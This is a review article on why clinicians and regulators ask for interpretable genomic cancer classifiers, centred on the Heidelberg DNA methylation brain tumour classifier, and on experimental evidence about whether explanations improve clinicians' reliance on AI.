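# Interpretable models for genomic cancer classification: why clinicians and regulators ask for them, and what standard an explanation would have to meet

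## What is a genomic cancer classifier, and what does it mean to explain its result?

A genomic cancer classifier is a computer model that assigns a tumour to a type, a tissue of origin or a risk group from measurements of the molecules in its cells. It is used alongside the older method, in which a pathologist identifies a tumour by examining thin stained slices of tissue under a microscope. The microscope is sometimes not enough, as with brain tumours. Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* that two tumours can look identical on the slide but differ greatly in how they behave and respond to treatment, while tumours that look different can share a molecular basis.

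Most classifiers use one of three kinds of measurement. Mutations are changes in the DNA sequence. The review *From Data to Decision* describes a model that sorts gliomas, a large group of brain tumours, into three types using clinical details and the mutations in 246 genes. Gene expression is the amount of RNA that cells make from each gene, which roughly shows which genes are active. DNA methylation is a chemical mark, a methyl group, on the DNA letter cytosine, usually at a CpG site, where a guanine follows the cytosine.

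Methylation is useful for diagnosis because each cell type has its own methylation pattern. A tumour keeps much of the pattern of the cell it grew from and adds its own changes, and the combined pattern survives even in tissue fixed in formalin and stored in paraffin. A methylation classifier compares a new tumour's pattern with those of tumours that experts have already diagnosed. It returns a list of candidate classes with a score for each, but gives no reason for the result.

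### Why the data are hard

The human genome has roughly 30 million CpG sites. Most diagnostic laboratories read a fraction of them with arrays, which are small chips covered with DNA probes. The older model reads about 450,000 sites and the newest reads 935,000. There are far fewer patients than sites. *crossNN is an explainable framework for cross-platform DNA methylation-based classification of tumors* (Yuan, Jugas and colleagues, 2025) describes an interpretable single-layer model built from 2,801 reference samples. It still used 366,263 sites after the uninformative ones were discarded, or about 130 for every sample. The samples covered 91 classes, so oligodendroglioma had 80 cases and one rare tumour type had 21. With so few cases and so many sites, some sites will separate any two groups by chance.

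The inputs also overlap in the information they carry, because neighbouring CpG sites tend to gain and lose methylation together. *MethConvTransformer*, a paper on detecting Alzheimer's disease from methylation, describes these groups of sites as spatially correlated blocks. The overlap doesn't harm prediction and may even help, since a failed probe has neighbours that carry the same information, but it makes the result harder to explain. If fifty sites carry much the same information, a list of the ten that "mattered" is partly arbitrary, and a second list with no site in common could be just as good.

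The sample is never pure tumour. Immune cells and normal brain tissue contribute their own methylation, which can shift the class the model assigns. The preservation method and array version also affect the measurements.

### The Heidelberg classifier

The best-known genomic classifier for brain tumours comes from the German Cancer Research Center and Heidelberg University. Its developers published it in 2018 and put it online for free, with 82 tumour classes and nine classes of non-tumour tissue. The current version, 12.8, dates from April 2025, according to a leaflet from Epignostix (2025), the spin-off company that sells it for diagnostic use. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The training set now holds 7,495 methylation profiles, and the number of subclasses has risen to 184,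 an average of about 41 profiles each.

Those subclasses are grouped into classes, then families, then superfamilies. Each entity also has a letter that indicates the evidence behind it. An (a) means that the tumour type is identical to one in the World Health Organization (WHO) classification, the international standard for naming tumours. A (d) means that the only evidence for the group is a cluster in a plot of methylation data. So far, there is little outside knowledge against which to check an explanation of a (d) result.

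The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions of the form "is methylation at this site above this value?" and ends in a vote for one class. Sill and colleagues first ranked the sites by permutation importance and kept the top 10,000. A site's permutation importance is how much worse the forest performs when that site's values are shuffled among the samples. To stop the forest from favouring common tumours over rare ones, they trained each tree on a sample in which every class was cut down to the size of the smallest.

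Raw vote shares make poor probabilities, so a second model, a multinomial logistic regression, converts them. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of the forest's votes for all the classes and exponentiates it. It then divides each exponential by the total of the exponentials, so the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The final score for a tumour type therefore depends on the votes for every other type as well, and an explanation of the trees alone leaves out part of the computation.

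In cross-validation, where the developers repeatedly hold back a fifth of the samples for testing, the classifier named the right subclass 95% of the time. Most of its errors fell between close relatives, such as subclasses of the same ependymoma group, and Sill and colleagues write that most subclasses have no direct clinical implications at present. (Sill and seven co-authors founded Epignostix and hold shares in it.)

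### From tissue to diagnosis

Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018), in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, describe how this works on the bench, from more than 2,000 cases. A pathologist marks an area of the slide where, ideally, at least 70% of the cells are tumour, and takes a punch of tissue two millimetres wide from the matching spot in the paraffin block. The laboratory extracts the DNA and treats about 250 nanograms of it with bisulfite, a chemical that alters unmethylated cytosines and leaves methylated ones alone. The DNA goes onto the array, and a scanner reads two brightness values at each site, M for methylated and U for unmethylated. Software combines them into a beta value:

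β = M / (M + U + 100)

A beta value near 0 means that hardly any copies of the site carry the mark, and a value near 1 means that nearly all do. The constant 100 keeps the ratio stable when both signals are faint. The sum of the same brightness values, plotted along the chromosomes, shows where the tumour has gained or lost stretches of chromosome. This copy-number plot is not used to calculate the class score, so it gives the pathologist partly separate evidence from the same chip.

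Before anyone reads the score, the Heidelberg team looks for handling errors. They compare the patient's recorded sex with the sex the data indicate. They also check whether two samples from one run share the same unusual gene amplification, a sign that DNA has leaked from one to the other. They found this in roughly 1 case in 300. An explanation of the model would not reveal these errors, because it can describe the computation accurately even if someone has swapped two tubes and the data come from the wrong patient's tumour.

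The classifier then scores each class. The scores are probabilities of mutually exclusive classes, so those of related subclasses can be added together. Capper and colleagues give the example of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, that scores 0.6 for one glioblastoma subclass and 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. No subclass reaches the usual threshold of 0.9, but the glioblastoma family does, with a total of 0.93. For the older version, the team chose a threshold between 0.84, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, and 0.96, which gave the highest specificity. Sill and colleagues keep 0.9 at the family level for version 12.8, partly because it is simple to communicate, though they acknowledge that it is stricter than most subclasses need.

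The classifier needs a threshold because its scores always add up to 1. If a tumour is of a type missing from the reference set, the classifier still divides the scores among 184 classes, all of them wrong. The threshold screens out such a tumour only if no class scores high enough to reach it.

Many real samples score below 0.9. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* reports that, among 75 children, 79% of tumours reached 0.9 at the superfamily level and 59% at the subclass level. Small needle biopsies do worse. In *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches*, 56% of 232 such samples passed 0.9 on the older version 11 of the classifier. Pathologists therefore regularly have to decide how much to trust a score such as 0.7. Capper and colleagues would generally discard anything under 0.5. If a sample has plenty of tumour cells and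 scores between 0.5 and 0.84, they treat the predicted class as a hint and look for confirmation, for example by sequencing the gene *BRAF* when the predicted tumour type often carries a mutation in it.

The final product is what the WHO calls an integrated diagnosis. According to *Updates on the WHO diagnosis of IDH-mutant glioma*, the report lists the tissue's appearance, its grade and the molecular findings separately, then combines them into one name. The fifth edition of the WHO brain tumour classification, from 2021, formally includes methylation profiling in this process. *Pediatric brain tumors* notes that it is a "desirable" criterion for several tumour types and an "essential" one for a few, including high-grade astrocytoma with piloid features. A pathologist cannot fully diagnose those few without a methylation result.

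In a sample report from Al Sharie and colleagues, a tumour at the back of the brain looks like a classic ependymoma. The classifier gives a score of 0.94 for the family of posterior fossa ependymomas and 0.87 for the class called PFA. The class score is below the threshold, so the laboratory reports a match to the family only. The pathologist still diagnoses PFA, based on the family match and a separate test showing that the tissue has lost a protein mark that PFA tumours typically lack.

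Further tests sometimes fail to settle a conflict between a tumour's appearance and its classifier score. Capper and colleagues describe a tumour that looked like glioblastoma but scored as pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma, a type that often has a better outlook. They did not find the *BRAF* mutation that would have supported the classifier's result, and the copy-number plot fitted both diagnoses. They reported both findings and left the tumour "not elsewhere classified". In other conflicts, they overrule the score. When a sample has the paired chromosome losses that define oligodendroglioma but scores highest for astrocytoma, they diagnose oligodendroglioma, because a low share of tumour cells is known to shift the score towards astrocytoma.

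The classifier can also change how doctors treat a patient, so it is reasonable to ask what its scores are based on. Sill and colleagues looked at 96 children's tumours that pathologists had first reported as high-grade gliomas, and version 12.8 assigned 22% of them, with scores of at least 0.9, to lower-grade subclasses. A child in that group might need less intensive therapy. LabMedica's *New NHS Partnership Expands Access to Epigenetic CNS Tumor Classifiers* describes the tool's rollout across the genomic laboratories of the National Health Service in England.

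### What would count as an explanation

People use "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" interchangeably. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the terms for models that analyze tissue images, and most of their distinctions also apply to genomic data.

An interpretable model is one whose structure shows how the inputs produce the result. Innani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tumour's grade from three quantities a pathologist already uses, including the count of dividing cells. A reader can see the weights and redo the sum by hand. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method applied to a finished model. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the result.

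Transparency means disclosing what a system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and where it fails. It need not explain any single result. The Heidelberg classifier is very transparent by the standards of commercial diagnostics. Its training code is public, its classes and evidence levels are in print, and researchers can apply for the raw data. Yet it is hardly interpretable in practice. Anyone can follow one tree in its forest, but there are more than 10,000, according to the review *Neurooncology*'s summary of an analysis by Benfatto and colleagues.

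Innani and colleagues also count a calibrated probability (a score that matches how often the model is right) as a kind of explanatory evidence. This stretches the meaning of "explanatory", because a doctor can use a score of 0.94 to judge how far to rely on the result, but not to understand how the model reached it. The score may well be more useful than an explanation.

An explanation can cover a whole model (global) or one patient's result (local). The permutation ranking that Sill and colleagues used to pick their 10,000 sites is global, because it shows which sites the forest relies on across all tumours. A local explanation would show which sites led the forest to give this child's tumour a score of 0.94. Neither kind can replace the other. For example, a site that separates two kinds of medulloblastoma may rank high globally but have had no bearing on the result for a particular meningioma.

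The two main criteria for judging an explanation are faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computed, and plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what experts already believe. An explanation can meet one criterion and fail the other. Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction under other names. They ask whether changing the highlighted feature changes the prediction and, separately, whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist.

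The following report is invented, and so is the classifier behind it.

> A 38-year-old woman has a tumour of the left frontal lobe. The classifier assigns it to the methylation family "diffuse glioma, IDH-mutant" with a score of 0.96. The result is based on raised methylation at 30 sites in CpG islands, which is expected in gliomas with an IDH mutation.

A neuropathologist would not object to this explanation, because gliomas with a mutation in one of the *IDH* genes do show heavy methylation at CpG islands, which are dense clusters of CpG sites. But suppose the software writes its "basis" line by looking up the winning class in a table of known facts. An engineer takes the patient's data, replaces the values at the 30 named sites, and at all the sites that vary along with them, with values from unrelated tumours, and runs the classifier again. The score moves from 0.96 to 0.95. When the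 engineer does the same to 200 sites outside the islands, the score drops to 0.35. The explanation is therefore wrong about what the classifier relied on, although its description of the disease is accurate.

The engineer had to replace the correlated sites as well as the 30 named ones. If the engineer had replaced only the named sites, an unchanged score would have proved little, because the correlated sites might have carried the same signal.

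Such a line is harmful because it reads the same when the classifier is wrong. If a fault on the chip had produced the 0.96, the report would still have cited CpG islands, and a doubtful pathologist would have been reassured. Reading more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because an explanation's faithfulness depends on the model and not on the wording. A very similar sentence would be roughly right for the real Heidelberg classifier. Benfatto and colleagues found that its trees picked out IDH-mutant gliomas mainly by their heavily methylated CpG islands. But that finding describes the class as a whole and doesn't establish what happened in one woman's case.

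Conversely, an explanation can describe what a real model used and still seem implausible to an expert. *Early detection and diagnosis of cancer with interpretable machine learning* lists the CpG sites that a set of tree-based models used to tell cancer from normal tissue. Only 65 of 221 sites in the breast cancer model met the usual test for a difference in methylation between the two, as did 56 of 318 for prostate and 29 of 179 for thyroid. In a related model for many cancers, the most important site lay in no known gene. An expert might reasonably call such a list implausible, because one would expect methylation at these sites to differ clearly between cancer and normal tissue. The list alone doesn't show whether combinations of sites carry information that single sites do not, or whether the models picked up something irrelevant.

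### Who is asking

Innani and colleagues argue that the useful question is when, why and for whom an explanation matters. Explanations of a genomic classifier's results matter to at least four groups.

The developer wants to find faults in the classifier, so the explanation must above all be faithful. A messy, surprising explanation is more useful for this than a tidy one, because it is more likely to reveal an error. Developers rely mostly on global explanations to find faults. A plausible explanation can mislead them, since a developer who sees familiar genes at the top of a list may stop looking for errors.

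According to *From Data to Decision*, the pathologist who signs the report and the oncologist who acts on it need the reasoning behind a prediction to judge its credibility. In practice, much of what they need is basic information about the result. *CIMPACT-NOW update 9* (2025) gives recommendations from an international group of brain tumour specialists on using methylation results in diagnosis. As Al Sharie and colleagues summarise it, a report should state the classifier version, the score and whether the tumour matches a class, a family or neither. For borderline cases, it also recommends a plot that places the patient's tumour among the reference tumours. Pathologists find such plots helpful, but the plots don't show how the classifier reached its result. Sill and colleagues draw theirs by applying a separate method to the same data, using the 10,000 sites that vary most, whereas the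 random forest uses the 10,000 that best separate the classes. The most helpful explanation for a pathologist may be one that points to a test. For example, if the score rests on a feature of *BRAF*-mutant tumours, the pathologist can sequence *BRAF*.

A regulator has to judge a product that will be used on thousands of patients, and a feature attribution for one patient helps little with that. The regulator has more need to know what the manufacturer claims, what evidence supports the claims, which patients the evidence covers and what happens when the software changes. Most of this is a matter of transparency. Doctors do not always put explanation first either. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that rated sound reference diagnoses, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based cancer tests, but explainability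 only as recommended.

Patients are likely to ask what the tumour is, how sure the doctors are, what the result means for treatment, and whether someone can check it. They will seldom ask about CpG sites. They may also ask why their diagnosis has changed, a question specific to classifiers that keep adding classes. *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* warns that a new result on reanalysis may reflect a finer set of classes rather than a change in the tumour. A patient whose glioma had one name under version 11 and has another under version 12.8 is owed that explanation, which a doctor can give without examining how the model works internally.

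## Why do clinicians ask for explanations, and do explanations help them?

Surveys can show that doctors want explanations, but not whether explanations would help them. Researchers have tested this by having clinicians judge cases with and without an explanation of the model's result. The findings only partly justify the demand for explanations.

### What clinicians ask for

The evidence closest to genomic classifiers comes from *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (Nittas, Ormond and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews held in 2022 with 17 experts about machine learning on tumour DNA data. The experts tended to bring up explainability and trust together. They argued that doctors and patients will trust a model only if they know its general logic and how it reached a particular result. One said that "in order to adopt something, you need to understand".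 Another thought it would be hard to convince a physician of anything outside clinical intuition with a black-box model (one whose workings nobody can follow).

Two of the 17 interviewees called explainability overrated and thought it would reduce performance. Nittas and colleagues illustrate this view with a quote from the same interviewee who had worried about convincing physicians. That person apparently believed both that doctors would want reasons and that a good model could not provide any.

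Only one of the 17 interviewees worked in a clinical setting, while 13 worked in academic research, and Nittas and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts. The interviews therefore mostly record what scientists expect doctors to want. When asked about barriers to clinical use, the interviewees cited access to molecular data, missing guidelines and the lack of proof that such models benefit patients. Explainability came up later, among the ethical concerns.

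For *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) mailed a survey to 399 randomly chosen US oncologists and received 204 completed copies between November 2022 and July 2023. Two of the questions were about who must be able to explain a model before doctors use it in the clinic.

| Who must be able to explain the model | Model that predicts outcome | Model that recommends treatment |
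|---|---|---|
| Researchers alone are enough | 13.2% | 7.8% |
| Oncologists | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Patients as well | 13.8% | 23.0% |

Most oncologists in the survey wanted explanations for themselves but did not think that patients needed them. Oncologists in academic practice had a quarter of their colleagues' odds of saying that patients needed them too. The survey does not establish what respondents meant by an explanation, which could mean transparency about a model's data and purpose or the reasons behind each result. Many respondents also had little experience to draw on, as fewer than half said they were familiar with models that support clinical decisions and 53% had no training in AI.

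A newer survey suggests that proof of performance matters at least as much. In January and February 2026, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*) invited all 42 oncologists in Luxembourg to take part, and 25 did. They chose a lack of validated tools most often as an obstacle (68%), followed by regulatory and legal uncertainty (64%) and a lack of trust in the output (52%). With so few respondents, the true figure for validated tools could be between 48% and 83%. Explainability was not on the list of obstacles, so the survey can't show how it would have ranked.

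Outside oncology, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports on staff in acute care. Among them, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its output increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. The 79% were agreeing with a general statement about trust, which doesn't show whether seeing an explanation would make them trust a particular model more, or whether that added trust would be justified.

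Clinicians also differ over what form an explanation should take. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) describes how cardiovascular professionals compared three kinds of explanation in a prototype warning system for heart failure. They liked SHAP, a feature attribution method, best, but none of the three met every need. They wanted SHAP as the default, with more detail on request for difficult cases. They also said that trust grows with familiarity and reliable performance, which an explanation cannot supply when a system is new.

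### Four reasons for asking

The reasons doctors and researchers give for wanting explanations are often grouped together as "trust". They are easier to assess separately, because each would require something different from an explanation.

Many clinicians want to check a result against what they already know about the patient, especially when the two conflict. A clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, would open the explanation if the model's rating was "high risk" and their own impression was "moderate", but probably not if the two matched. Nittas and colleagues' interviewees likewise expected explanations to matter when an algorithm's result differs from the physician's judgment. In brain tumour diagnosis, this would happen when the slide suggests one type and the classifier assigns another.

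Doctors with this habit have no reason to open an explanation when they make the same mistake as the model, so the explanation cannot correct the mistake. It can help only with errors that they already half suspect.

Clinicians also ask for explanations so that they can catch faults in the model. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and trust in deep learning for cancer imaging*, argue that explanations let physicians notice when a model relies on artefacts or on the peculiarities of one hospital, and is "right for the wrong reason". In Hantel and colleagues' survey, 76.5% of oncologists agreed that they should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% felt confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. An explanation of one patient's result would not show whether a classifier learned from enough children, or from enough patients of African ancestry.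 For that, a doctor needs a description of the training data.

Doctors also expect to answer for the decision. Borra and colleagues write that clinicians cannot justify or contest a recommendation they do not understand. The surveys differ on who is responsible, partly because their questions differed. When Hantel and colleagues asked who should be responsible for legal problems caused by AI, 90.7% of respondents named the developers and 47.1% named physicians. In Luxembourg, 88% of respondents thought they would bear the main legal responsibility for an error. Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues consider this a rational reading of current law.

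An explanation is useful to a doctor in that position because it gives them something to write in the notes. But an unfaithful explanation, like the invented one about CpG islands, could do that just as well.

Finally, the doctor has to discuss the model's recommendation with the patient. Hantel and colleagues asked oncologists about a case in which an approved model recommended a different treatment from the one the oncologist had planned. The most common response, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. Even among respondents who had said that patients need not be able to explain such a model, 34.5% chose this response. These respondents would have the patient choose between two recommendations, one of which the patient might have no means of assessing.

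Of the oncologists, 81.4% wanted patients to consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions, but only 56.4% wanted the same for diagnosis. This distinction matters for genomic classifiers because one that identifies a tumour's type is a diagnostic tool, though its result can determine the treatment. Some writers doubt that patients need to understand the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a catalogue of published arguments, includes the view that "patients trust technology if their doctors recommend it". If so, justifying the model's use depends on the doctor's reasons for recommending it.

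### The argument that doctors won't rely on a black box

Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, make the demand for explanations a rule for designing models. Both work at the Sloan Kettering Institute, and their examples are mostly models that predict cancer survival or use genomic data.

Bektaş and Gönen argue that a model that guides cancer treatment must meet a higher standard than one that a laboratory uses to explore data. A black box may do well in tests by exploiting a spurious correlation, and nobody will notice until it causes errors in practice. Physicians are also unlikely to rely on outputs that come without a justification, so an opaque model may never reach patients, however accurate it is. Bektaş and Gönen conclude that developers should build interpretable models rather than add post-hoc explanations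 to opaque ones, because those explanations only approximate the model and can be inconsistent or misleading.

One of their examples predicts the volume of a tumour from gene expression. It sorts genes into biological pathways, which are sets of genes that work together in one process, and compares patients pathway by pathway. The overall similarity between patients *i* and *j* is a weighted sum:

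K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β₁K₁(xᵢ, xⱼ) + β₂K₂(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + β_M K_M(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each K measures how alike the two patients are in one pathway, and each β is a non-negative weight that the model learns. A pathway with a weight of zero does not affect the prediction. A doctor could therefore see that the prediction rests mainly on, say, two pathways, without looking at thousands of genes. Bektaş and Gönen also favour models that justify a prediction with similar earlier patients, since clinicians often reason from cases they remember.

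Their claim about physicians is partly a prediction, and they cite no survey or experiment with doctors to support it. Pathologists routinely use the Heidelberg classifier although it gives no reasons, which fits the claim poorly. In a smaller example, all 25 oncologists surveyed in Luxembourg had used large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Five said they used them to support clinical decisions, though they judged for themselves what counted as such use.

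Bektaş and Gönen could answer that doctors *ought* not to rely on a model's results without an explanation, even if they do. That argument is better than the prediction but harder to establish, because it holds only if doctors who see explanations make better decisions than doctors who see only the results, especially when the model is wrong.

### What happened when researchers tested it

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this question directly in an early large trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed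 two cases alone and six with a model's prediction. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately given the model a systematic bias.

The study randomly assigned participants to see either the predictions alone or the predictions with an explanation, which consisted of image-based markings showing what the model was responding to. Without any model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

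| What the clinician saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and explanation | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model. This gain was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no model.

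The markings openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Many clinicians still went along with the model, even though the markings showed it was using the wrong features. The result also counts against the prediction that doctors will ignore a model that gives no reasons, because the group that saw only predictions followed the biased model far enough to lose 11 points.

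These were written cases, so no patient was at risk and no doctor could be sued. Doctors might be more careful on the ward, or they might be busier and less careful.

In more recent work, explanations have had better results when they take the form of written reasoning. In *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images. A control group worked without a language model. The others received a model's suggestions in one of several formats, including step-by-step reasoning and a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could account for the findings).

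*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), a trade press account, reports that radiologists made the best diagnoses and relied on the model more appropriately when it gave step-by-step reasoning. Although doctors know the differential diagnosis format well, it made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A statement by LMU Klinikum (2026), the university hospital in Munich, adds that short answers and unexplained lists can foster misplaced confidence.

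The contrast with the chest X-ray trial may come from what each type of explanation lets a doctor check. A coloured patch on an image shows which area influenced the model's answer, but not what the model detected there. Written reasoning contains claims about the patient, such as that a lesion has a smooth edge, and a radiologist can compare each claim with the image. The radiologist could do this even if the text did not describe how the model actually reached its answer, because the claims are about the patient rather than the computation.

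The finding about lists is relevant to methylation reports because a methylation classifier also returns a list of candidates without reasons. The comparison is limited, though, because the classifier's list comes with calibrated scores and a threshold.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested the kind of model that Bektaş and Gönen recommend, which explains a prediction by comparing the case with earlier ones. The task was to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician each judged 65 images in three stages, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and its explanation.

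The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3, a change that could easily have been chance (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always accepting its estimate. All ten went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the last improvement.

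The averages hide large differences between participants. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without them, and neither age, experience nor previous attitude to AI predicted which ones. Participants seemed to know whether they were benefiting, since those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve their estimates. With ten people, though, a few individuals can produce this pattern.

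The experiment closest to cancer diagnosis is also the hardest to interpret. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians involved in breast cancer care to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with suggestions from a model that was right 81% of the time. Later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, the location of the suspected tumour, and areas of high and low confidence within it. The extra explanation did not significantly reduce mental effort, and marking the tumour's location raised reported stress. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, also found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis.

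Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians made more mistakes when the model displayed high confidence (90% or more), which they attribute to over-reliance. This finding is doubtful because of the published p-values. The paper reports a 1.5-point drop in accuracy with high confidence as significant (p = 0.020) and an 8.7-point drop with low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). For both to be true, the high-confidence estimate would have to be about thirty times as precise as the other. The two estimates are about equally precise for the paper's other outcomes, and they would be here too if the p-values were switched, so Rezaeian and colleagues may have swapped them by mistake. If so, the significant result is that clinicians did worse on images the model was unsure about, which is unsurprising because those images were probably harder.

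### More trust, or better-placed trust

Many studies count an explanation as successful if doctors trust the model more after seeing it. Whether that is good depends on the model. Nicolson and colleagues separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far the model actually influences a person. They measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

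If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213, the weight is 0.65, because the sonographer moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model's estimate. The average weight in the experiment was also 0.65 before clinicians saw any explanations. With explanations it was 0.71, which was not a significant change.

A high weight is good only if the model is closer to the truth than the doctor. Nicolson and colleagues therefore call reliance appropriate when a person avoids both over-reliance, which is following the model when it is worse than they are, and under-reliance, which is failing to follow it when it is better.

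The difference matters in a hypothetical case where a classifier chooses between two diagnoses for each of 100 tumours and gets 90 right. Whenever the pathologist overrules the classifier, the report gives the other diagnosis.

| | Right results followed (of 90) | Wrong results followed (of 10) | Total followed | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| Explanation that always reassures | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
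| Explanation that helps to tell right from wrong | 85 | 2 | 87 | 93 |

The reassuring explanation produces much more trust than the discriminating one, since the pathologist now accepts every result. It even raises accuracy, because the classifier is usually right. But the pathologist no longer catches any of the classifier's mistakes, so all ten go into the reports. The discriminating explanation barely changes how often the pathologist agrees with the classifier, so researchers who measured only trust or agreement might consider it a failure.

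Several experiments measure only whether explanations increase clinicians' trust, or find that trust and accuracy don't always change together. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted a model's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with the result and SHAP values. Developers can learn from this that doctors prefer a sentence in medical language to a chart of each input's contribution, but not whether the advice deserved the extra acceptance.

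Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed that the format of an explanation can by itself affect doctors' trust. They gave 22 general practitioners diagnostic suggestions for patients with shadows on the lung, which might be early cancer, tuberculosis or inflammation, and presented the explanation as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors trusted the highlighted text most, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right. They were right more than 95% of the time whether the system was more or less reliable, which left little room for one format to outperform another. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations helped.

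In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment, the clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates at each stage, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or trust. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be due to chance. The clinicians' agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations put some participants off because they did not match how those participants judge an image by eye. If so, doctors may distrust an explanation because it is unfamiliar, even when it describes the model accurately.

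Broader reviews also find that explanations have mixed effects. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could raise trust, while confusing ones had no effect or lowered it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, identified 11 in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. Some used good explanations, but others relied on confidence signals or feedback on performance. Over-reliance or a related bias still appeared in three of the 11, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

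The experiments support some of doctors' demands more than others. The radiologists' experiment shows that written reasoning can help a doctor check a result. Explanations have done much less to expose a faulty model, and they mostly failed to do so in the trial that provides the best evidence. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helps a doctor answer for a decision or a patient understand it.

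### Images and genomes

Almost all the experimental evidence with accuracy figures comes from cases involving chest X-rays, other radiological images or ultrasound, sometimes with the patient's history and laboratory results. None of the experiments described here tested how pathologists judge a methylation, gene expression or mutation classifier with and without an explanation. The genomic evidence comes from interviews, mostly with people who were not practising doctors.

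*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) counted 371 studies of explainable AI for radiological cancer images published from 2017 to 2024. Only 193 of them reported any validation of the explanations, usually by asking experts or users, and only 45 reported connecting the model to a clinical decision support system.

These results may not apply to genomic classifiers, because a radiologist and an imaging model work from the same image. In the chest X-ray trial, a clinician could see that the model had marked bone and know that bone density does not cause pneumonia. A pathologist who learns that a classifier relied on a beta value of 0.82 at a particular CpG site can't check that against the slide, which doesn't show methylation, and few people could say what value to expect at one site out of 10,000.

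Explanations that only list sites may matter less in genomics than explanations do in imaging, although the pathologist has no other view of what the classifier did, which is a reason to think they matter more. If clinicians often failed to act on a visible clue that the model was wrong, they are unlikely to do better with a clue they cannot interpret. The risk of over-reliance may also be greater, because a doctor who doubts an imaging model can look at the scan again, while pathologists often order methylation profiling because looking at the tissue has not settled the diagnosis.

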